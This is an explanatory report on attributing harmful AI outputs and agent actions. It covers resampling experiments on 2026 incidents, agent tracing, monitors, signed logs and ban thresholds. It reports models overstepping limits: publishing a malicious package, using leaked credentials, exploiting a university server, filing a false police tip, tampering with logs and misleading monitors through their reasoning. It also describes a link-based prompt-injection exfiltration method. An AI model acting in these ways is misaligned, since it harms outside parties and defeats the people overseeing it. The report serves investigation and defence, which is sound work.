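| Evidence added to the transcript | Runs with any action against the real company |
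|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A forceful note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version. If so, the margin of error on the difference between the first two rows is about 19 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect from the registration record. The banner's effect is too large to explain by chance. Most of the remaining actions in the banner row only read public pages or user data. Permission was the missing factor, much more than knowledge that the company was real.

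Mythos 5 went further and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's leaked credentials to get into a live database. Throughout the run, the model's chain of thought mostly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to this plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real increased the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Adding such evidence at an earlier point, before the model had done anything harmful, also did not significantly change its actions.

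A blunter edit did change the model's behavior. When the researchers added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The model's view of its surroundings therefore affected its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. An investigator who had tried only the milder edits might have concluded that the model would act the same way whether or not its victims were real.

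The position of an instruction also mattered. The researchers inserted a reminder, in the user's voice, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came right before the model's next action, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity came between, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

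Suppose a user tells a coding agent to leave the live website alone, and several turns later the agent changes it. The reminder experiment gives reviewers a reason to look at the agent before suspecting that the user had stopped caring about the restriction or had never meant it. It also gives them a reason to insert any edit where the original text stood, since the same sentence can have a much larger effect at the end of a transcript than three turns earlier.

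In the third incident, an internal research model attacked outside systems until it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers resampled from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced this to 0%. The researchers also began the model's reasoning with a sentence of their own. The model backed off in every run when they wrote that the situation was real, in none when they wrote that it was simulated, and in 14% when they wrote a neutral sentence. The neutral sentence is a useful control because its result suggests that any interruption to the model's reasoning may change the outcome a little.

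Macar and colleagues object more generally to researchers writing sentences into a model's reasoning. In the decision-making tasks they studied, such edits had small and unstable effects. They prefer to sample many continuations and select those in which the model itself wrote the kind of sentence they want to study. Edits can still be useful, since Anthropic's inserted sentences moved the rate from 0% to 100%. But a sentence that a model would almost never write can't easily explain what the model did in the original run.

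Anthropic also replayed the transcripts with other models. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back on the internal model's transcript. A newer model can therefore look safe when tested on one complaint and worse than its predecessors on another. The replays don't show what the newer models would have done from the beginning, because each replay started from another model's actions and lasted only one turn.

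### Why Anthropic revised its July account

Anthropic had already published an explanation of three of these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, which repeatedly described what Claude "believed". It said the models had been wrongly told they had no internet access, mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and acted accordingly. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* repeated this explanation, reporting that Mythos 5 uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

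The July account relied on what the models had written about their situation. Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet simulated in its chain of thought, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based only on what Claude said. It said it had found this out late because it had hurried to disclose the incidents. It now thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that they had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm.

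Several tests supported the change. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the rest of the transcript, and the copies interpreted 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly interpreted new evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about the task or its own earlier actions led it to interpret the evidence differently.

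The models' answers also depended on how the researchers questioned them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

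An abuse team could make the July mistake in a much smaller case by asking a chatbot why it wrote something unsafe and recording its answer, "the user appeared to want it", as the cause. The answer might be true, but it is also generated text, and a different question could produce a different answer. The team can test the explanation by re-running the request without the passage that supposedly showed what the user wanted and checking whether the model still produces the unsafe output.

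The July account also credited the internal research model with stopping on its own, and cautiously concluded that more advanced models might respond better. The September replays suggest that stopping may have been luck. If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, and each block of ten were independent, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent. If they are closely correlated, many runs might never stop.

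The package would never have reached PyPI if the internet had been properly disconnected, and in September Anthropic still described the misconfiguration as the immediate cause. But it no longer thought this was enough to explain what the models did once they had access. Anthropic's interpretation of Mythos 5's inner state remains uncertain, because the tools that read the model's internal activity gave only weak signs that it doubted its own statements, and those tools can produce false descriptions.

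AISI separately investigated its own incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the compaction summary, a digest of earlier work that lets an agent continue when the full history is too long. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing.

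Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared for a further one in all 25 runs with 16 added statements. Yet with about four or more added statements, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

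This supports Anthropic's finding that a model's statements about its situation can be a poor guide to its actions. One difference is that a single unambiguous line was enough to make Mythos 5 abandon its original route to PyPI. Anthropic put that line in the latest tool output, whereas AISI put its warning in a summary of earlier work. Given the momentum effect, position may explain part of the difference, but the incidents also differed in other ways. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap between statements and actions in only three of the models.

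### Practical limits

The cost depends mostly on the length of the task. In the chemistry example, 200 runs of each of five versions produce 1,000 replies. At an assumed five cents each, that is $50, which is reasonable when a business is about to lose its account. Doing this for 10,000 flags a day would cost $500,000 a day. A reviewer can start with 20 runs of a neutral rewording, which would cost $1. If the true failure rate is 30%, the chance of seeing no unsafe output in 20 runs is less than 0.1%, so this smaller test is enough to catch common failures. Reviewers can also use the results of one test for every account flagged for the same kind of request.

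Long agent tasks take far longer to re-run. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating one 200 times from the start would take roughly 2,000 to 6,800 hours. Starting from a later point saves most of this time, but Anthropic warns that the model may then continue the bad behaviour already in the transcript. An investigator could therefore learn what would have stopped an attack at that point without learning why it began.

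Finding the transcripts also takes work. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million of them and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* judged that almost no other developer could do this, and noted that an incident from January still went unnoticed until August. An abuse team usually has the easier job of examining a conversation that somebody has already flagged.

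The test works best with the whole conversation, so privacy limits its use. A user who appeals over one reply may not want staff to read 30 earlier turns about a divorce, and sampling produces hundreds of new texts built on the same details. The service could ask for permission during the appeal and have software grade the replies, with people reading only a few disputed ones. Where a contract requires zero data retention, the service may have no conversation to re-run. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes an Anthropic system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If such a system keeps a flag but deletes the text behind it, nobody can later test whether the model was at fault. The customer might supply a copy, but the service would need a way to check that the customer hadn't altered it.

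Re-running some requests is itself harmful. A service that repeatedly re-ran a suspected request for sexual images of children could produce hundreds more of them, which is a crime in many countries. Investigators would have to rely on the existing record, or on tests that stop before the model generates an image.

Developers also retire models. The replays on newer Claude models gave such different results that a service can't use a successor in place of the version the user had. A service that wants to offer this test on appeal has to keep each old version available, along with the system prompts and filters used with it, for as long as users can appeal. An operator that buys access to a model through an API often has to depend on the developer to do this.

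Investigators can't safely let a re-run agent send the same email or attack the same website again. They can replay recorded tool responses until the agent does something different, but then they need a simulator to produce new responses, and the agent may notice the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected the simulation too often. In 89% of runs in a separate set of simulated exercises, it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

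This kind of suspicion can distort the results in either direction. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may act more recklessly because it expects no real harm, while one that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. AISI found that recent Anthropic models were much more aware of such tests, so it couldn't tell how much of their improvement was genuine.

Grader error matters most when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly marks 2% of safe ones as unsafe. If 60 of 200 replies are unsafe, the grader will report about 57, which hardly affects the conclusion. If only 1 is unsafe, it will report about 5, and if none are, about 4. A reviewer would then think the model fails about 2% of the time when it fails rarely or never. Anthropic could not check all its graders' decisions by hand. It had the most confidence in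 comparisons between versions, because the same errors tend to affect both sides, and urged caution about the absolute rates. It also trusted its resampling results less than the models' written reasoning and answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

Blind grading may also require hiding the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the chain of thought, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. A chatbot's explanation of why its reply was harmless could mislead a grader in the same way. Anthropic has also described experimental scenarios in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, so people need to check a sample of any model's grades.

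Even a carefully restored history may be false. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that the agents had tried to tamper with logs while cheating on their tasks. Logs that an agent can edit are a poor starting point for a re-run, and repeating the re-run doesn't make them more reliable.

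## Tracing a harmful action taken by an agent

When a chatbot writes something unsafe, the user's request is usually a few lines earlier in the log. But an agent can take hundreds of actions on one short instruction, and the harmful one may come hours after the user's last message. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, the models alternated between reasoning and using tools with no human turn in between.

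The people affected also see different parts of what happened. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent to find out what competitors charge for delivery. The agent visits 60 websites, and on one of them it guesses a staff password to reach a price list. The shop owner sees only a table of prices, while that competitor sees a login from an unfamiliar internet address. If the agent runs in a data centre, the address belongs to a cloud company and the competitor learns very little from it. If it runs on the shop owner's laptop, the address leads to the shop, and the competitor will reasonably think that a rival broke in.

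Some agents ask the user to approve certain actions first, but an approval is weak evidence that the user was responsible if the request didn't explain the action or the user didn't read it. The shop owner can't tell from a request to run "prices.py" that the script guesses passwords, and someone who has approved 40 harmless commands will probably approve the next one without reading it.

### Working back to the first harmful step

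An investigator can start from the harm and work backwards to the first action that the user, or a third party, could reasonably object to, which may come well before the event that drew attention. For example, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. According to Anthropic, the model had needed a phone number to register an email address, so before publishing the package it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked and opened an account. An investigator who looked only at the package would miss the attempt to use the payment credentials, which was already well outside the exercise.

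The position of the first harmful step also affects how to interpret the user's messages. If the shop owner wrote "great, keep going" after the agent had guessed the password, the message can't have caused the guess. It might show that the owner approved of the guess, but only if the agent had already reported it.

Once the investigator has found the step, five questions help to explain it.

1. Did the user request it? The investigator looks for the action itself in the user's words, since a request for delivery prices is not a request for a password.
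2. Did the request imply it? Booking a flight implies entering the passenger's name in a form, because nobody can book one otherwise. Comparing prices doesn't imply logging in as a competitor's employee.
3. Had anyone authorised it? Permission can come from the operator's instructions or from the owner of the system, but being able to reach a system isn't permission. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after assuming the company was part of the exercise, partly because its website was reachable.
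4. Did an injected instruction prompt it? The investigator checks the pages, files and messages that the agent read before the step.
5. Did the model choose it? This is the likely answer when the others are all no, but a log with missing entries can also produce four noes. Re-running the task from just before the step gives more direct evidence.

The answers can overlap, especially when the request is vague. If the shop owner had added "I don't care how you get them", the agent would still have chosen the method, but the owner would have invited it to choose a bad one. A malicious user could write vague instructions on purpose, so that the agent does the forbidden part and the user can deny asking for it. One sign of this is that the user learns what the agent did and then gives it the same instruction for the next competitor.

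### The invented homicide tip

The Philadelphia case shows how these questions apply to a real action. It comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. The model wrote in the tip form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false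 tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police dated the submission to 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive". Anthropic said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The first four prohibitions name particular actions, but "destructive" requires judgement. Whoever wrote the list might have meant forms that delete records. A false sighting doesn't delete anything, but it could waste detectives' time or direct them towards an innocent person.

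The first harmful step was submitting the form, since an invented sighting does no damage until somebody receives it. Nobody had requested a false tip, though the task implied doing something with the page, and filling in the form was an obvious thing to try. Anthropic had neither explicitly authorised nor prohibited the submission. The page invited members of the public to come forward, but this wasn't an instruction planted to control an agent. That leaves the model responsible, since it invented the witness and sent the statement. The gap in Anthropic's list made that easier, but following the list didn't require making up evidence about a killing.

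Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but says its view of these cases may change with further analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This caution is sensible, given that Anthropic had to withdraw its July claims about what other Claude models believed. Whether Claude was in some sense pretending makes little difference to attribution, however, because no person sought the false tip.

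### Eighty-one days

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It had begun reviewing old test transcripts on 23 July, five days after the submission, but started with cybersecurity tests. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the review reached lower-risk tests such as this one last. That order was reasonable for finding hacking, but it delayed the discovery of the tip because the task had seemed harmless.

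Anthropic ended the testing process on the day it found the tip, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Its own report gives the date as 8 October, the day the two sides met. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", while Anthropic said it had shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete.

The police had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. No one at the department had reviewed it. Officials didn't tell ABC News why it went to spam, so the filter might not catch another false tip.

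### What the police could have concluded

If a detective had read the tip in July, they would have had a short text, a time, some empty fields and, if the website recorded it, an internet address. The tip could have come from a nervous witness, a hoaxer, a spam program, someone using an agent to mislead the police, or an agent acting without its user's knowledge.

The text includes a request for the police to make contact, but the model left the name and contact fields empty. It also mentions a description, although Bot Mutiny notes, citing Anthropic, that the website gave no description of the perpetrator. Neither inconsistency proves much, since a real witness might have heard a description from a neighbour and lost their nerve before typing a phone number. The model may have left the fields empty because Anthropic had told it not to enter personal data. If so, an instruction meant to make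 the test safer also made the tip look more like one from an anonymous witness.

The detective therefore couldn't have established from the submission alone that a model wrote it, or whether anyone had asked for it. An internet address might have led to Anthropic or its cloud provider, and the detective could then have found both answers in Anthropic's transcript. But if a customer's agent had sent the same words from a home computer, the address would have led to the customer, who would have denied writing the tip, as a hoaxer would. Without the agent's log, the police would have had no good way to tell the customer from a hoaxer.

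### Workarounds during ordinary tasks

Anthropic's other cases began with everyday work. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on the Korean forum of the machine learning toolkit PyTorch, lists the tasks as web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. The right-hand column below is an inference about what each site's owner would think.

| What the agent was doing | What it did | How it might look from outside |
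|---|---|---|
| A scientific analysis that needed a tool on a university's server | Mythos Preview could not reach the tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands | Someone broke into the server |
| A statistics project for an Anthropic researcher | Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee | The researcher avoided the fee |
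| Filling in forms and stopping before the last step | Claude sometimes submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page | Someone filed a careless or bogus application |

The researcher's case is closest to what a customer might experience. The researcher had a legitimate project, but the agency knew only that someone had used its token to get paid data for free. If the agency had complained, a service that attributes every action to the account holder would have blamed the researcher. Anthropic could see from its log that the model had obtained the token itself.

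Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This describes the university server and database cases well, but the Philadelphia tip less well, since no reported restriction kept the model from doing a harmless example task. The form submissions in the table seem to come from a mistake about how the website worked, which needs a different fix from persistence even though the user is innocent in both cases.

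Repeated mistakes are weaker evidence of intent in an agent than in a person, because an agent that misunderstands a form can make the same mistake every time it runs. Novaknown, drawing on other news reports, describes 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and officials processed none of them. An official who received 19 such applications in a month might well suspect a campaign, but a single repeated misunderstanding could also explain them.

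Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had named the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It also recognises that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. An abuse team therefore shouldn't treat a loosely worded request as a sign of bad intent, since most people would write something like "Get me the figures from this dashboard".

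### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An injected instruction changes what an agent does without any new input from the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes how this could happen in Claude's chat product, which could recall the user's earlier conversations and open web pages. A hostile page might therefore contain an instruction to add the user's recent answers to a web address and visit it, which would send the answers to whoever ran the site.

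To keep Claude from leaking private data in a web address it had built, Anthropic had restricted its page-opening tool to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. But Ayush Paul found that the tool also accepted links embedded in web pages. In principle, an attacker could provide 26 links, one for each letter, and instruct the model to spell out a secret by opening the matching links in sequence.

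An investigator would struggle to recognise such an attack from a list of actions alone. Each entry would show Claude following a link on a page, and the stolen information would appear only in the order of the clicks. The investigator would need the text of the page as Claude read it. Returning to the website later may not help, because the attacker can delete the instruction after it has worked.

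If the log contains a suspicious passage, the investigator still has to show that it caused the action, because agents read plenty of hostile text that they ignore. Good evidence would be that the agent abandoned the user's task just after reading the passage, or sent data to an address that appears only in that passage. The investigator can also remove the passage and re-run the step to see whether the agent still takes the action.

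A malicious user could fake a prompt injection. Someone who wants an agent to attack a website could put the instruction on a page they control, ask the agent to summarise the page, and then claim to be the victim. The investigator should check how the agent reached the page and who gained from the action. If the agent found the page through a search and followed an instruction to send the user's emails to a stranger, that suggests a third party was responsible. A newly created page that the user supplied, with an instruction to attack the user's former employer, suggests the user planted it.

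### Monitoring the agent and monitoring the user

Tracing an action after the harm has happened is slow, so developers also run monitors during the task. An abuse monitor checks whether a user is trying to do something forbidden, and a departure monitor checks whether an agent is going beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's two monitors for GPT-6 Astra do. A service needs both because neither check can replace the other.

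| Case | Is the user abusive? | Did the agent depart from the user's instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an agent to break into a former partner's email, and it does | Yes | No |
| The shop owner's agent guesses a password | No | Yes |
| An agent forwards an inbox because an email told it to | No | Yes |
| A user asks for a fake bank login page, and the agent also deletes the user's files | Yes | Yes |

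A service that ran only a departure monitor would let the agent break into the email account, because the agent was following instructions. If the service ran only an abuse monitor, it might stop the password guessing but record the shop owner as an attacker. Running both helps the shop owner only if the service combines their results. If the abuse flag goes to the team that makes decisions about accounts and the departure flag goes to the engineers, the account team may never learn that the agent acted on its own.

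Anthropic has built a monitor of the second kind for its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. None of this requires judging a user, so the classifier can act on fairly weak evidence without accusing anyone.

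A departure monitor has to consider what the user would have wanted as well as the literal instructions. A monitor that checked the Philadelphia run only against Anthropic's list might have passed it, because the list didn't mention forms. An abuse monitor might have passed it too, because the tip contains no threat or obscenity. To catch it, a monitor would have to recognise that somebody who asks for examples of tasks on web pages doesn't want a false witness statement sent to the police. But a monitor that infers more about users' unstated wishes will also interrupt more actions that they were happy with.

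Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have stopped the three hacking incidents it studied closely. The cyber classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked all three. The classifiers in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have blocked two. Classifiers built to stop malicious users can also stop a model that exceeds its limits.

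Another monitor, which read the models' reasoning after the event, caught two of the incidents but would have missed Mythos 5's because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts gave reasons to distrust that claim. An agent's reasoning can mislead a human reviewer in the same way. Reviewers should read what the agent did before reading its explanation, and if its reasoning includes "the user has authorised this", they should look for the authorisation in the user's own messages.

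### How often agents overstep

The clearest published rates of agents taking offensive cyber steps, such as guessing passwords, come from hacking tasks. They don't measure how often agents take such steps during routine tasks, which is what an abuse team would like to know. The UK AI Security Institute's rate for Mythos 5 comes from an exercise that, Anthropic notes, was deliberately given internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI incident had no solution within the permitted limits. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

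Monitoring gives much lower figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. In a coding test for destructive behaviour, the same model acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time when the testers had written the beginning of its output. The two results concern different behaviours, but the gap is another reason not to use a test rate as a base rate.

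Even a rate of 0.01% may not be negligible for long tasks. If a completion is one response from the model and a task takes 300 of them, about 3% of tasks would include at least one circumvention. This assumes that the events are independent. A blocked agent will probably try several workarounds in a row, so the true share of tasks would be lower. The monitor will also have missed some cases. And circumventing a restriction covers much more than attacking a system, so the figure doesn't measure the rate of offensive steps.

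### Agent identifiers and signed logs

An outside website could trace an action more easily if agents identified themselves. An agent identifier is a code, sent with each request, that identifies the session and the company running the agent. If the Philadelphia tip had included one, the police could have seen that software sent it and could have asked Anthropic about that session. The code needn't reveal the user, because the company can keep the link between sessions and customers private. The company can also change the code for every session so that websites can't use it to track a person across sites.

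A plain code is easy to copy, so a hoaxer could attach Anthropic's name to a false tip. A digital signature prevents this. The company signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, already provides a way to sign web requests. But a malicious user can run an open-weight model that sends no identifier, so a missing code wouldn't show that a person had written the message.

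The identifier leads only to a session, so the investigator also needs a reliable record of what happened in it. Anthropic has described simulated deployments in which agents altered records or hid a code change, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. In a signed log, a separate system records each action, its result and the instruction or page that came before it. Each entry also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. An intruder can't hide the change by recalculating all the hashes, because the system has signed the latest entry.

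Such a log shows that nobody has altered the entries since the system wrote them, but not that the system recorded everything. An agent may start a second program and do its damage there, where the log doesn't record it. Network records can fill some of these gaps because they show which outside systems a computer contacted, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. After the hacking incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. The letter says Anthropic did not answer the same question in August.

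Reviewing logs matters as much as collecting them. Anthropic already had a transcript of the Philadelphia run but took 72 days to find the tip in it. A service that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the transcript by then. Keeping logs longer exposes more of users' private material, so a service might keep full logs briefly and then retain only the entries for actions that affect outsiders, such as submitting a form, sending a message or making a payment.

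## Deciding what happens to the account

Even after reading the log and re-running the request, a reviewer will rarely be certain what the user wanted, but the operator still has to decide what to do with the account. Whether a ban is justified depends on how likely misuse is and on how much harm would result from banning an innocent user or leaving a malicious one active.

### How sure to be before banning someone

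As with other penalties, the operator should ban an account only if the probability of misuse exceeds C1 / (C1 + C2), where C1 is the harm from a wrongful ban and C2 is the harm from leaving an abuser's account open. If C1 is nine times C2, the threshold is 90%.

A 90% threshold means odds of 9 to 1. In the invented day of chatbot traffic, 180 flags came from successful misuse and 1,090 did not, so misuse accounted for 14% of flags, or odds of about 0.165 to 1. Further evidence raises those odds to 9 to 1 only if abusers are about 55 times (9 / 0.165) as likely to produce it as the other people with flags.

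Once a reviewer confirms that the output is unsafe, the 1,000 classifier errors can be excluded, and the odds of misuse rise to 180 to 90, or 2 to 1. The remaining evidence then has to favour misuse by only 4.5 to 1 to reach the 9 to 1 needed for a ban. If the user also reworded the request after a refusal, and abusers do this twice as often as innocent users, the odds become 4 to 1. That is a probability of 80%, so the operator should still not ban the account.

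The threshold moves with the two costs, as the following examples show.

| Cost of a wrongful ban compared with a missed abuser | Probability of misuse needed | Further evidence needed, starting from 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times as high | 99% | About 600 to 1 |
| 9 times as high | 90% | About 55 to 1 |
| Equal | 50% | About 6 to 1 |
| One-ninth as high | 10% | None |

The last row might apply to someone who seems to want help making a biological weapon. Missing that person could lead to so much harm that the operator should act on weak evidence. But an operator that applied a 10% threshold to all 1,270 flags in the example would ban everyone flagged, including about 1,090 people who had not obtained an unsafe output on purpose.

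This happens partly because the formula compares a ban only with doing nothing. The operator could instead pause the account for an hour while somebody reads the conversation. If the pause prevents 95% of the harm, C2 for an immediate ban should include only the remaining 5%. C2 is also lower if the abuser can easily open another account or download an open-weight model, because a ban then prevents less harm.

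The same costs determine how much a review is worth. Suppose a wrongful ban costs $900 and a missed abuser costs $100. At a 67% probability of misuse, the expected cost is $300 for banning the account and $67 for leaving it open, so without more evidence the operator should leave it open. A review that settled the question would be worth up to $67. That value peaks at $90 when the probability is 90%, the threshold for banning, and falls to $9 at 99%. Reviewers' time is therefore best spent on cases near the threshold, though many queues put the most alarming cases first.

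Blocking an output needs less proof than banning a person because the operator only has to know whether the output is unsafe, not who caused it. In the example, 270 of the 1,270 flagged outputs are unsafe, or 21%. A user whose output is wrongly blocked loses one reply and can usually ask again. If letting an unsafe reply through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is 10%, so the flag alone is enough. The same flag is far too weak to justify a ban, which would take away every future reply and perhaps years of stored work.

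### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Few companies publish figures that could show how often they ban the wrong people. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals, and reversed 42,000 bans. The table also covers the three preceding half-years, with percentages calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
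|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.4% |

Anthropic can ban people for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and it doesn't publish how many bans fall into each group. Someone who opens an account from an unsupported country may never have received an unsafe output, so the last row can't be read as an error rate of either 0.4% or 10.6%.

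Few banned users appeal, with about one appeal for every 29 bans in early 2026. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts may not bother, but an innocent person may also find it quicker to switch to a competitor. An innocent user's appeal can also fail, particularly if the reviewer sees the same misleading excerpt as the first reviewer.

Suppose a company bans a million accounts, 900,000 for breaking regional rules and 100,000 for unsafe outputs, and 20,000 of the bans for unsafe outputs are wrong. A quarter of those 20,000 users appeal and half of the appeals succeed, which gives 2,500 reversals. If another 20,000 users appeal and lose, the company will report that it reversed 10% of appeals and 0.25% of bans, even though 20% of its bans for unsafe outputs were wrong. It would report the same figures if only 2.5% of its bans for unsafe outputs were wrong, all 2,500 of those users appealed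 and won, and 22,500 others appealed and lost.

The half-yearly ban figures may not be comparable. For late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its terms of service and regional rules. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had begun to count more kinds of ban or had only described the same kinds more fully.

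That change can't explain the jump in 2026, because the longer list of grounds was already in place during the previous half-year. Bans then rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, while the share of bans that were appealed stayed at about 3.5%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, banned a different mix of people, or become more willing to reverse bans. To tell these explanations apart, it would have to publish the figures for each ground and have staff recheck a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

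### The Codex bans over reverse engineering

In October 2026 many people were using AI agents for reverse engineering, taking a finished device or program apart to learn how it works. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything connected Claude Code or Codex to the software inside a television, printer or baby monitor. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes people reviving gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned and removing surveillance adverts from their smart TVs. Then some Codex users reported warnings, restrictions and bans for "cyber abuse".

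Most of what is known comes from the users. The dates below come mainly from VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). The last row comes from *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Date | What users reported | What OpenAI or its staff stated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | OpenAI banned a four-year-old account after its owner tried the tool with Codex | |
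| 23 October | OpenAI banned log4j, who had worked on Samsung televisions, at a cost of about $500 | |
| 26 October | | An engineer called such blocks "mostly accidental" |
| 2 November | A developer got a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code | |
| 3 November | log4j posted a screenshot of an email from OpenAI | The email called the deactivation incorrect, apologised and restored access |

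The user log4j said they had only done local reverse engineering and had never used OpenAI's services to exploit a vulnerability. Two days before the ban, they had published their work on a 2025 Samsung television. OpenAI's email supports their main claim that the ban was a mistake. But it didn't mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong, so it doesn't confirm the rest of what they said. For the other users in the table, there is no public finding either way.

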